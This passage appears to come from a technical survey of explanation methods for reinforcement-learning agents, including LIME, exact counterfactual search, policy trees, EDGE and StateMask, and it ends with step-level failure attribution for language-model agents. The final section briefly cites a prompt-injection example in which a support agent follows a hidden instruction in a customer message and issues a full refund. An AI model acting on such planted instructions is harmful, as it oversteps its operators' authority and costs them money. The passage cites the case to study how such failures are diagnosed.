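Some agents output Q-values instead and take the action with the highest one. In SVERL's terms, fitting a single Q-value explains a prediction. A feature that raises the value of every action equally would get a large weight even though it has no effect on the choice, so the gap between the two best Q-values is a better target. For the can-collecting robot on a low battery, the gap is 14.7 − 14.2 = 0.5 in favour of recharging. If the agent outputs a continuous command, such as a steering angle, $y$ is the command. If it outputs several commands, each needs its own linear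 model.

An explanation is easiest to use when its features are quantities a person understands and can imagine changing one at a time, but an agent's inputs are often not like this. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames stacked together, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), because a single frame leaves out information such as motion. If LIME greys out a patch in only one of these frames, an object disappears for an instant and then returns, which may never happen in the game.

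In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyzed how the standard LIME software alters tabular data. By default, the software divides each feature into four ranges that hold equal numbers of recorded values. To make an altered copy of a state, it picks one range at random for each feature separately and draws a number from it. On average, only a quarter of the features stay in their original range, so a typical copy is far from the original.

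If the model is linear, this procedure provably gives weights proportional to the model's true coefficients, and features the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the explanation depends only on which range each feature falls in, so it can change completely at a boundary between ranges. As a car approaches an obstacle, the explanation could therefore change abruptly at some arbitrary distance, even if the policy responds smoothly.

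The kernel width is a trade-off, since a narrow kernel makes the fit noisy by counting only a few altered states, while a wide one makes the line cover regions where the policy behaves differently. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, at certain widths, the weight of a feature that matters can cancel to zero. It is therefore worth repeating the fit at several widths and distrusting any feature whose weight vanishes or changes sign.

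### Why this action and not that one

People who ask why an agent braked usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things, reports that most authors in this area think all why-questions are contrastive. The event is the fact, and the alternative is the foil. Rachum and colleagues stress that the same fact has different explanations for different foils.

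LIME can handle this with a subtraction. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations, so the weights for "brake rather than swerve" are the weights for braking minus those for swerving. Suppose a car can brake, swerve or coast, and LIME gives these weights for the probability of each action:

| Feature | Brake | Swerve | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
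| Speed (per m/s) | +0.04 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Free space in the next lane (per m) | −0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |

Each row adds up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Speed has a weight of 0.12 in the explanation of why the car braked rather than coasted, but zero in the explanation of why it braked rather than swerved, which depends only on the next lane. Subtracting one action's weights from another's requires the same altered states, kernel and features for every action. If Lasso selects different features for braking and swerving, their weights can't be compared directly.

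A surrogate can also be designed to give contrastive explanations. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) trains a decision tree to separate the foil from everything else. It then compares the branch that the current input follows with the nearest branch that ends in the foil, and reports the conditions that differ. The paper tests this method on three classification tasks but not on policies.

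Unlike the previous two approaches, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) lets the user compare the expected consequences of the learned policy with those of a second policy that prefers the user's suggested action. It builds the second policy by adding a bonus to the learned Q-values wherever the user's question applies. This suits questions about whether an action is a good choice, while LIME is better suited to explaining what triggered it.

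### Two distance readings and a speed

Perturbing one feature at a time causes trouble when two features together encode a third quantity. Take an agent that drives toward an obstacle and sees its distance in two frames 0.1 s apart, 23 m and then 21 m. The car covered 2 m in 0.1 s, so its speed is 20 m/s. Suppose the agent sets its brake force by speed alone, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$b = 0.5 + 0.1\,(v - 20), \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

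The policy doesn't brake below 15 m/s, brakes at half force at 20 m/s, and brakes fully above 25 m/s. The user doesn't know the formula and hopes to learn about it from LIME.

The user shifts each reading at random by up to 1 m, independently of the other. The shifted readings could be 24 m and 20 m, which imply a speed of 40 m/s, or both 22 m, which imply a speed of zero. Even hard braking changes a car's speed by only about 1 m/s in 0.1 s, so this car could have been travelling at roughly 19 to 21 m/s. Only about 10% of the altered states imply a speed in that range.

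Between the speeds at which the brake is fully off and fully on, the brake force rises by 0.1 for each extra m/s. But if the user fits a line to all the altered states with equal weight, its slope is 0.047. More than half of the samples correspond to speeds outside this range, where the brake force is constant, and they lower the slope. The usual check would not reveal the error, because the line still accounts for 85% of the variance in brake force among the samples.

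Now consider a second agent that follows the same formula up to 30 m/s but releases the brake completely above that speed, which it never encountered in training. At any speed this car could have had, the two agents brake identically. Their explanations differ anyway:

| Altered states | Agent | Fitted weight on speed (per m/s) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds of 19 to 21 m/s | Either | 0.100 | 100% |
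| Independent shifts of up to 1 m | First | 0.047 | 85% |
| Independent shifts of up to 1 m | Second | 0.022 | 21% |

The kernel doesn't distinguish the realistic samples from the others because it measures distance in the raw readings. For example, readings of 24 m and 22 m imply the original speed and readings of 24 m and 20 m imply twice that speed, yet both pairs are equally far from 23 m and 21 m. Limiting the shifts to 0.1 m would keep speeds between 18 and 22 m/s, but the distance would then barely vary, so a user would learn how the agent responds to distance only over a tiny range.

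Changing the features works better. The user can sample the speed between 19 and 21 m/s and the current distance between 20 and 22 m, then compute the earlier reading as the current distance plus 0.1 s times the speed. The policy still receives two distance readings, but the line is fitted to speed and distance, which gives the correct weights of 0.1 for speed and zero for distance.

A car standing still 22 m from an obstacle is possible, but it isn't a slight variation on a car moving at 20 m/s. With four stacked readings, shifting each one independently also creates states that no car could be in, where the speed changes by up to 40 m/s from one interval to the next. The software's default sampling is worse because it draws each reading from the full recorded range. It can put an earlier reading of 90 m next to a current one of 21 m, which implies a speed of 690 m/s.

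### What a correct weight leaves out

The zero weight on distance is useful because it shows an engineer that the agent ignores distance, which is a dangerous flaw. A car that can lose 1 m/s in 0.1 s needs 20 m to stop from 20 m/s at full force, and 40 m at half force. This car has 21 m left and is braking at half force, so it will not stop in time unless it brakes harder.

The weight on speed is correct too, but it doesn't show why the car was going at 20 m/s so close to an obstacle. LIME treats the speed as given, although the policy's own earlier actions produced it. If the speed was constant, the obstacle was 61 m away two seconds earlier, and the agent could still have stopped comfortably. The user could run LIME on that earlier state, but would first have to know to look there. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) likewise criticizes single-step explanations in general for failing to detect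 poor decisions whose effects appear only later.

### Keeping the altered states realistic

Impossible samples are common in ordinary tabular data as well. Burger generated altered records around 250 people in a census dataset, using five numerical features. With independent noise, 72.86% of the records broke a physical constraint, such as by having a negative capital gain. With noise that preserved the correlations between features, the figure was 73.20%. This is probably because capital gains and losses are zero for most people, so either kind of noise pushes each below zero about half the time.

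Sampling from real records avoids the problem. One of Burger's procedures draws from the 150 training records closest to the case being explained. For a policy, one can run the agent and sample from the states it visited, much as SVERL uses conditional state occupancy. But if some features always change together in those states, the fit cannot separate their effects.

Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) tried an intermediate fix in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*. Their agent controls a radar that must divide each 2.5-second cycle between tracking known targets and scanning for new ones. The radar can track up to five targets. The agent's state has 16 numbers: two coordinates and a tracking cost for each target, plus a penalty variable that keeps tracking within its time budget. The tracking cost measures the uncertainty about a target's position. The agent's action is a set of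 five tracking times.

Ordinary LIME adds independent noise to all 16 numbers. Distant targets have higher costs because they are harder to track, but independent noise can pair a nearby target with the cost of a distant one. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on recorded states to predict the five costs from the other 11 numbers. Their modified version, DL-LIME, perturbs only those 11 and uses the network to predict the costs. Both versions used 10,000 altered states per decision.

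| | Error against the agent's action | Average utility when acting | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | 43,900 | – |
| LIME | 2.27 | 40,100 | 0.42 |
| DL-LIME | 1.95 | 44,900 | 1.70 |

The repair reduced the error by 14% and took four times as long. Lu and colleagues give no unit for the error. If it is in seconds, like the tracking times, then 1.95 is most of the 2.5-second cycle and even the better surrogate is inaccurate, although they describe its plotted time allocations as closely resembling the agent's. The utility column was measured by letting the surrogate control the radar and refitting it at every step. DL-LIME scored slightly higher than the agent it was imitating, so utility is not a measure of fidelity here.

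In the explanations, the strongest influence on a target's tracking time was its own previous tracking cost, followed by the costs of the other targets. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent weighs all targets against each other. That is plausible, but the repair makes it hard to separate the effect of cost from that of position. In the altered states, the costs are computed from the other features and add no information, so the fit's split of influence between the costs and those features is partly arbitrary. A target's cost also depends on how long the radar tracked it in the previous cycle, which is not an input to the network. As with the speeding car, a high cost may result from the agent's own earlier neglect.

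### Repeated fits

LIME samples randomly, so two runs can give different results. *Green LIME* (2025) identifies this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) gives a simple way to measure it, which is to run LIME several times, rank the features by weight each time, and average the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. A result of 1 means every run gave the same ranking.

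Users can also repeat the fit to get a steadier answer. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), for example, ran LIME 20 times for each patient. Repeating the fit can take too long for an agent that acts continuously. Twenty runs of DL-LIME would take 34 seconds, but the radar makes a new decision every 2.5 seconds.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews dozens of LIME variants, many intended to improve stability. S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the regression, DLIME replaces random samples with real neighbours from the training data, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity. The variants are hard to rank because about half of the papers came without code, and many compared their variant only with the original LIME.

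Stability is also weak evidence of correctness. In the braking example, the weights from runs with 1,000 altered states each would differ by only about 0.001, but they would all be near 0.047 when the correct weight is 0.1. High fidelity on the samples doesn't guarantee correct weights either. When Burger changed how LIME drew its samples for 250 census cases, the weights shifted without a comparable change in fidelity.

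A surrogate can fit well on average but badly at the point of interest. In another of Burger's experiments, on a two-dimensional classification problem, the mean squared disagreement between surrogate and model was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the input being explained. Most samples lie further out, so they dominate the average. Someone explaining a policy should therefore report the error near the state being explained, and measure it on states the agent could really be in.

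### PolicyExplainer

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, took their inspiration from LIME but dropped the random samples. Their tool, PolicyExplainer, fits one decision tree to the whole policy, using every state and the action the agent takes there as training data. They let the tree overfit on purpose, since it never has to handle a new state, and it matched the policy in at least 99% of states. The tool answers three types of question:

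- **Why this action?** It follows the tree's branch for the current state and lists the conditions along the way.
- **Why not that action?** It finds the nearest state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both states side by side.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It shows the three branches that lead to the action and cover the most states.

One example is a robot that can carry two boxes but has learned to carry only one. A user asks why it moved east rather than picking up the second box. The comparison shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. Knowing this rule is enough to predict the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why training led to such an inefficient rule.

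Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with an earlier tool that explains in text. All ten rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, significantly higher than the text version, and some gave up on the text. Three HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer on a drug-treatment agent also found it easier to use. The study measured how clear and trustworthy the explanations seemed, but did not test whether participants could predict the agent's actions.

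PolicyExplainer finds the nearest state by straight-line distance, so the result depends on the unit of each feature. Changing a feature from metres to kilometres could change the answer to the same question. The method also requires a list of states, so Mishra and colleagues reduced the HIV problem, which has continuous measurements, to the 568 most important states the agent encountered. High fidelity on those states does not guarantee high fidelity for a patient whose measurements lie between them.

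### Rules that test and correct a policy

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, used LIME as one component of a method called LEGIBLE, which searches for weaknesses in a policy:

1. Run the agent and record its states and actions.
2. Apply LIME to a sample of these decisions and add up each feature's weights for every action.
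3. Learn short rules for when the agent takes or avoids an action. The rule learner prefers conditions that separate the cases well and that involve features with high LIME scores.
4. Extend each rule by symmetry. In Pac-Man, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also yields rules for the other three directions.
5. Run the agent again and force it to obey the extended rules. If it earns significantly more reward, it had failed to apply its own rule in all the situations where the rule makes sense.

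The agents had missed some obvious cases. In two Pac-Man levels, reward rose when Tappler and colleagues enforced the rule against walking into walls in all four directions. Across six levels, between 8% and 16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. The results were less clear in driving, where random rules revealed more weaknesses in three of the five environments. In one of those three, the extended rules revealed a weakness only 5% of the time, little more than the false-alarm rate expected at a significance threshold of 0.05.

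They then combined the most helpful rules and left them in force:

| Environment | Original reward | With rules | After training twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Highway, fast version | 48 | 194 | 74 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

In all 11 environments, the rules helped more than the extra training. Part of the benefit comes from the symmetries, which a person has to supply. Tappler and colleagues report no comparison without LIME, so its contribution is unknown. LIME's samples may also be unrealistic. Four yes-or-no features give the direction of the nearest pellet, and if LIME perturbs them independently, a sample can place that pellet both north and east.

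The rules also helped explain the agents' behavior. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm kept running into dangerous ghosts, while those trained with DQN were more careful. In the small level, ghosts appeared about equally often in the rules for both (ratios of 0.78 for PPO and 0.82 for DQN). But features that show whether a ghost is currently harmless appeared much less often for PPO (0.21) than for DQN (0.60). The PPO agents seem to have learned to chase ghosts without checking whether it was safe.

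### Exact search instead of a surrogate

When states are discrete, one can do without a surrogate and simply check the neighbouring states. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for policies that always take the same action in the same state. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, plus 1 for each categorical feature that differs:

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

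The search starts from the state to explain and queries the policy in every state one step away. If the action is the same in a state, the search continues to that state's neighbours; otherwise it records the state and does not expand it further. This produces a robustness region, which is the connected set of states in which the agent acts the same way, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the closest states in which it acts differently. The method uses no kernel width or random sampling and has no fitting error.

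Elashkin and Grumberg compared agents at three stages of training in the Taxi game. In one state, the taxi is on the passenger's square and should pick them up. The fully trained agent does so, and its robustness region has only three states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. If the taxi or the passenger were elsewhere, the agent would drive instead. In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. Halfway through training, the agent still chose the wrong direction there, and the region had one state. By the end of training, it had 125. Whether a large region is desirable therefore depends on the action, since a pick-up should depend on the exact situation and a direction of travel should hold across many.

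The same search found a fragile decision in a small grid world called MiniGrid. The agent was moving forward, but the region for this decision had only two states, compared with 16 in other states where it also moved forward. Almost any change in its position or direction would have made it turn, which could not be seen from its average reward.

To be exact, the search has to visit the whole region and its border. This is easy in Taxi, which has only 500 states. For larger problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals. It doesn't map the full region, and the amount of computation it needs depends on how far away the nearest change of action is. The small Pac-Man levels above have 69 features. If each were binary, 69 states would differ from the starting state in one feature, 2,346 would differ in two, and about 12 million would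 differ in five or fewer. LIME would use the same number of queries in every case, but it wouldn't be guaranteed to find the change of action.

Continuous problems are harder to fit into this scheme because the user has to divide each feature into steps, and the answer is exact only for the resulting grid. Ten steps for each of the radar scheduler's 16 inputs would give 10¹⁶ states. The scheduler's output is also continuous, so almost any change in the state would alter the tracking times slightly. The robustness region would therefore shrink to a single state unless the user decided how large a difference counts as a new action. With raw pixels, the search could still find the smallest change that flips the decision, but seeing that a pixel is slightly brighter would not help a person understand the decision.

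Exact search can still include impossible states. STACHE searches all 500 of Taxi's states, though only 404 are reachable. The three-state region for the pick-up covers three of the four possible destinations. The fourth is presumably the square where the passenger is already standing, which would leave no trip to make. Elashkin and Grumberg include such states deliberately, to test the policy in situations that may never arise in normal play. Including them is reasonable for finding bugs, but a user who wants to know what could have changed the agent's decision in practice should first remove the counterfactuals that cannot happen.

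## Extending a surrogate over many steps

LIME and exact search both explain a decision using states that resemble the current one. Neither follows the agent forward in time, so neither can show what the decision leads to. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) also uses a local surrogate, but defines "local" states as those the agent can reach from the current one by following its policy, even if their feature values are very different.

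The car that brakes by speed alone applies half force at 20 m/s with 21 m left. LIME with realistic samples gives the correct weight on speed, but it doesn't show the crash that follows, because it samples only slightly altered copies of the present state. A simulation shows that the brake force weakens as the car slows and would reach zero at 15 m/s, so the car hits the obstacle after about 1.2 seconds, still moving at more than 16 m/s.

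A reachable neighbourhood also leaves out impossible states if the simulator is accurate. Mern and colleagues argue that a surrogate fitted to arbitrary perturbations wastes explanatory capacity on states that don't matter for control. But unlike LIME's, their neighbourhood shows what the agent will do next rather than which feature made it act. A user who watched the simulated crash would still have to work out that the agent ignores distance.

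### Building a policy tree

The method needs a simulator that can start from any given state, and a policy that outputs Q-values or action probabilities. It builds the tree as follows:

1. Make many copies of the present state. The root of the tree is the action the agent takes there.
2. Advance every copy by one time step in the simulator. Chance events differ between copies, so the copies spread out over different states. Drop those whose episode has ended.
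3. Find the agent's preferred action in each new state, and rank the actions by the number of copies that prefer them.
4. Put all the copies into one group that takes the most common action, and compute how much this costs. If the cost is above a threshold $\delta^*$, open another group for the next most common action. Stop when the cost is low enough or the number of groups reaches a limit.
5. Make each group a node of the tree and repeat from step 2 up to a maximum depth. Do not extend groups with too few copies.

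For an agent with Q-values, the cost is the return that the copies lose, by the agent's own estimate, when they take their group's action instead of the one they prefer:

$$\delta = \sum_{p}\Bigl[\max_{a'}\hat Q(s_p,a') - \hat Q(s_p,a_{\text{group}(p)})\Bigr]$$

Each node lists an action, the share of copies that reached it, an estimated value and some example states.

Suppose a car slows down as it approaches a pedestrian crossing, and the user simulates 1,000 copies of this moment. (The numbers here are invented.) One step later, the agent prefers to keep slowing in 620 copies, to speed up in 340 and to swerve in 40. If every copy kept slowing, the 340 would lose 2 points of return each and the 40 would lose 0.5 each, for a total loss of 700. With a threshold of 50, the algorithm opens a second group for speeding up. The 40 copies in which the agent prefers to swerve join the slowing group,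 where they lose least. The total loss falls to 20, and the algorithm moves on to the next step.

| Now | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down (100%, value 6.7) | Slow down (66%, value 5.6) | Stop (40%, value 4) |
| | | Speed up (26%, value 8) |
| | Speed up (34%, value 9) | Keep speed (34%, value 9) |

A passenger could see from this tree that the car has a 40% chance of stopping, but not that it might swerve. Since the loss is a sum, a single copy that loses 20 points counts as much as 40 copies that lose 0.5 each, so a rare but serious mistake can stay below the threshold.

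The 40 copies also continue with their group's action instead of the agent's, so their later states are those of a car that slowed down when the agent would have swerved. The tree therefore covers the states that its own simplified policy can reach. Mern and colleagues guarantee that an agent controlled by the tree will stay on its branches, but the original agent may leave them.

### How much return the tree loses

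In their main test, an agent decides where to start vaccination programmes during a simulated epidemic. At each step it picks one of eight cities, and the episode ends after five cities have a programme. The score falls with infections and deaths. Mern and colleagues trained a neural network for this task and built trees for 100 random starting states, each from 2,000 simulated copies. They also fitted LIME with 2,000 samples and let each surrogate make the decisions:

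| | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −149.8 | – |
| Policy tree | −152.2 | 1.6% |
| LIME | −184.2 | 23.0% |

One tree also showed that the agent favored cities where many people were still susceptible, rather than starting with the most heavily infected ones. A vaccine would have time to protect more people in the cities it favored.

The comparison favours the tree, because the tree does not act alone. At each step after the first, the original network scores the actions that the tree allows, and the agent takes the best of them:

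$$a = \arg\max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}^T} \pi(a' \mid s_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}^T$ is the set of actions on the branches below the current node. If the tree listed all eight cities at every node, it would match the network's score exactly without explaining any of its choices. The 1.6% therefore measures how much the agent loses when the tree restricts its options, not how well a person could use the tree to predict the agent's next choice. LIME's linear model chooses actions without the network, so a fairer test would also select the tree's branch without it, using the example states stored in the tree.

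Mern and colleagues varied the settings in a small gridworld, where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid traps. Each move goes in the intended direction with a fixed probability and is random otherwise. When that probability was 0.7, the tree lost 8.0% of the return, and at 0.9 it lost 4.4%. At 0.5, the agent did badly with or without the tree, and the difference was not significant. When moves always succeeded, the loss was zero. Without randomness, all the copies stay together, so the tree is a single line showing what the agent will do.

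The other settings are harder to interpret, because in this test the original policy took over as soon as the agent reached the end of a branch:

| Setting (moves succeed 90% of the time) | Loss | Average depth of a branch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 4 actions, maximum depth 10, threshold 0.01 | 4.4% | 4.2 |
| 16 actions | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| Maximum depth 3 | 1.3% | 2.0 |
| Stricter threshold (0.005) | 5.7% | 4.2 |
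| Looser threshold (0.1) | 3.1% | 3.1 |

A looser threshold reduced the loss, even though it allows cruder grouping, which should make the tree worse. Mern and colleagues attribute this to the shorter branches, which return control to the original policy sooner. In all five rows, the loss divided by the depth is between about 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points per step. The losses have standard errors of up to one point, so the table is weak evidence that any of these settings makes a tree more accurate.

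Trees are useful to a person who must approve an agent's actions one at a time. Mern and colleagues give the example of a security analyst working with an agent that defends a computer network. The tree shows that the agent will mostly keep scanning one part of the network and will clean a machine only after it detects malware. The analyst therefore knows what is likely to follow if they approve the first scan.

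The need for a simulator is the main obstacle outside games and planning problems. *TalkToAgent* (2025) also explains actions by simulating the most likely future, and acknowledges that real applications may lack a suitable model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) replaces the simulation with extra training. Its method learns to predict the expected outcome at each future time step, up to a chosen horizon. It can also do this for actions the agent would not take, so a user can compare two options. However, each prediction is an average. In the pedestrian example, the method could give the chance of speeding up at each step, but would not show that a car that speeds up two steps from now must have slowed down in between.

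### Abstract policy graphs

A tree starts from one state and has to be rebuilt for the next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises the whole policy at once in an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

The method requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, but no simulator. It discards transitions in which the current policy would have acted differently. Then it groups the states by action and splits each group along yes-or-no features that separate high-value states from low-value ones. The importance of feature $f$ in group $c$ is

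$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the states with the feature off and on, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their shares of the group. Splitting continues until no importance exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$ in size. Finally, the method counts how often the recorded transitions lead from each group to each other group.

Topin and Veloso interpret $\varepsilon$ as a limit on how much changing one feature should alter the expected value. But the square root in the formula is at most 0.5, so a finished group can still consist of two halves whose average values differ by $2\varepsilon$.

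One test of the method used a simulated factory in which the agent makes items from other items. A state lists which items the agent has. In one graph, a node contained every state in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and the node's action was to make item 1. Item 1 required exactly those two items, so an operator could check that the agent had learned the right rule.

In factories with 15 items and about 33,000 states, the graph identified which features mattered in a state with over 93% accuracy when the method was given only 10% of the states, and with 98.7% accuracy when it was given 80%. The graph also predicted the agent's future actions reliably when production had no random element. When production was random, predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. An arrow's probability is an average over all the states in a group, and the graph models the next group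 as depending only on the current one, so after a few steps it has lost the details of the agent's starting state. Mern's tree keeps those details by carrying each simulated state forward.

The graph's advantage is its small size. As the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

Grouping by value can fail when different situations have equal value. The perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player from the section on explanation targets expects a draw everywhere, so every state has a value of zero and no feature has importance. The graph would have one node for each square the agent can play, combining forced blocks with harmless moves. Topin and Veloso note that users can substitute another measure for the value function. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups states by how likely the policy is to move between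 them, which applies the idea of a reachable neighbourhood to the whole policy.

### Time steps as features

Trees and graphs describe what happens after a decision, but when an episode ends badly, a developer usually wants to know which moment caused it. A surrogate can help find that moment by taking the whole episode as input, with the time steps as features and the final reward as the target.

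Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, built such a surrogate from recorded states, actions and rewards alone, so it also works on a black-box agent. A recurrent network reads the episode in order and turns each time step into a vector. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns similar outputs to similar inputs, turns each vector into a number $f_t$. It takes into account both how similar two time steps are and how similar their episodes are. A linear model then predicts the final reward:

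$$y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t + \text{noise}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of time step $t$. In the standard version the weights are the same for every episode, so step 50 has the same weight in every game of Pong, wherever the ball is. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues add the steps in that game that correlate strongly with the globally important ones. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later method called AIRS uses a neural network to estimate each state's contribution within a given episode.

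LIME queries the policy on altered inputs, whereas EDGE learns only from recorded episodes. Its weights therefore show which steps help predict the result, not necessarily which ones caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict a loss almost perfectly, but by then the agent may already have been too far away to reach the ball.

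*Divergent Paths* (2026) applies the same kind of prediction to language-model agents. It predicts an agent's final outcome from the steps so far, and uses the prediction to stop unpromising runs early rather than to explain the outcome.

### Changing a step changes the steps after it

A researcher can test whether a patch of an image matters to a classifier by greying it out and leaving the other patches alone. The steps of an episode cannot be altered independently in this way. If the agent had moved its paddle left at step 50, the state at step 51 would have been different, and the agent's next action probably would have been too, so changing only step 50 in a recording produces an episode that could not have happened.

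Guo and colleagues recognised this problem when they tested EDGE. They replayed the recorded actions up to the most important stretch of the episode, made the agent act at random during that stretch, and then let it finish the game normally. Their score compares the length $l$ of the stretch with the change $d$ in the final reward:

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

$T$ is the length of the episode and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in reward. A stretch that covers 10% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum scores about −1.6. A lower score is better because it means a short stretch had a large effect. Guo and colleagues call this score fidelity, although it measures the effect on the reward and not agreement with the agent's actions. EDGE had the best scores in all three games.

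Another test of EDGE also forced the agent to act at random at the 30 steps that EDGE most often identified as important across the agent's winning games. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best alternative method. In two games with simulated wrestlers and footballers, EDGE's lead was only about one to two points, within the variation between runs.

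Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, dropped the surrogate and experimented on the agent directly. They trained a second network, the mask, to decide in each state whether the agent may act or must take a random action. The mask's goal is to randomise as many actions as possible without changing the expected return. The states in which it leaves the agent alone are the critical ones. Across ten games, the mask changed the return by 5% on average and by 15% at worst. Cheng and colleagues then randomised the actions at the 10% of steps that each method considered most important, and measured the change in win rate in percentage points:

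| Game | Steps chosen by EDGE | Steps chosen by StateMask |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (a runner against a blocker) | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Connect Four | −33.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.25 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −83.0 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute EDGE's poor results in some games to its statistical model, which performs poorly on long episodes. But in You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues had measured a drop of 35.1 points for EDGE when they attacked a fixed set of 30 steps. The size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers set up the attack, so these results are comparable only within a paper.

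StateMask has to run the agent many times in a simulator, which EDGE avoids. It can also overlook steps whose effects cancel out. If one action gains as much as another loses, the mask can randomise both without affecting the return and will treat neither as critical.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to several agents that share what they learn about critical states. In four games, random actions at the steps it selected lowered the reward by 15% to 16%, compared with about 13% for EDGE and 12% for StateMask. These results deserve caution because another measure in the same table has identical values for each older method in all four games, and the text describes MAGIC-MASK's drop in reward as the smallest when the table shows it is the largest. EDGE also beats StateMask in every game here, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues found.

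### Finding the step at which a language-model agent failed

Developers of language-model agents now face the same question. Such an agent works in steps, reasoning, calling software tools and reading the results. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and sends the customer a courteous reply. The refund call does the damage, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Asking another language model to read the transcript and name the faulty step works poorly. The best accuracy reported with the 2025 benchmark *Who&When* was about 14%.

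Shah's method keeps the recorded steps before step $k$, draws a new action at step $k$ from the same agent, and lets the agent continue from there. After many repetitions, the user can compare the share of bad outcomes with the original result. Restarting from an irrelevant early step also redraws every later step, which gives the agent another chance to get the important step right, so the early step appears to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome significantly.

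Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, calculated the extent of this problem in a chain of four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1. The first three steps are coin flips. Of these, only the second, a retrieval, affects anything. The fourth step, which executes the decision, copies the retrieval's result with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and execution results. In the recorded run, both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

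There are at least three ways to treat the later steps after redrawing one. The user can redraw them too, let the agent decide again with the same random numbers as in the recorded run, or force them to stay as recorded. Each gives a different change in the average outcome:

| Step redrawn | Later steps redrawn | Same random numbers | Later steps forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant coin flip | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
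| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant coin flip | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the later steps are redrawn, the first coin flip has the same effect as the retrieval. Mahale proves that this holds for every possible run of the chain, so more samples would not separate the two. Forcing the later steps to keep their recorded results does separate them, but it can create unrealistic combinations. If the retrieval changes from 1 to 0, the execution step would still produce its recorded result only one time in ten. Forcing that result creates a combination that resembles the two distance readings that implied an impossible speed.

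Reusing the random numbers looks like the best compromise here, but it fails in the 10% of runs in which the execution step does the opposite of the retrieval. In those runs the two halves cancel, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval's effect is therefore exactly zero, the same as an irrelevant step's. Mahale writes that an exact zero "does not certify that a step did nothing".

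Even when the numbers are correct, researchers can disagree about which step to blame. In 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule always selected the execution, but the retrieval had the largest effect with shared random numbers in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the outcome became inevitable at the execution but the retrieval made the difference. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) instead defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, and uses 184 failed runs with that step labelled. A method that looks for the last chance of rescue could do badly on such a test even if it is correct by its own definition.

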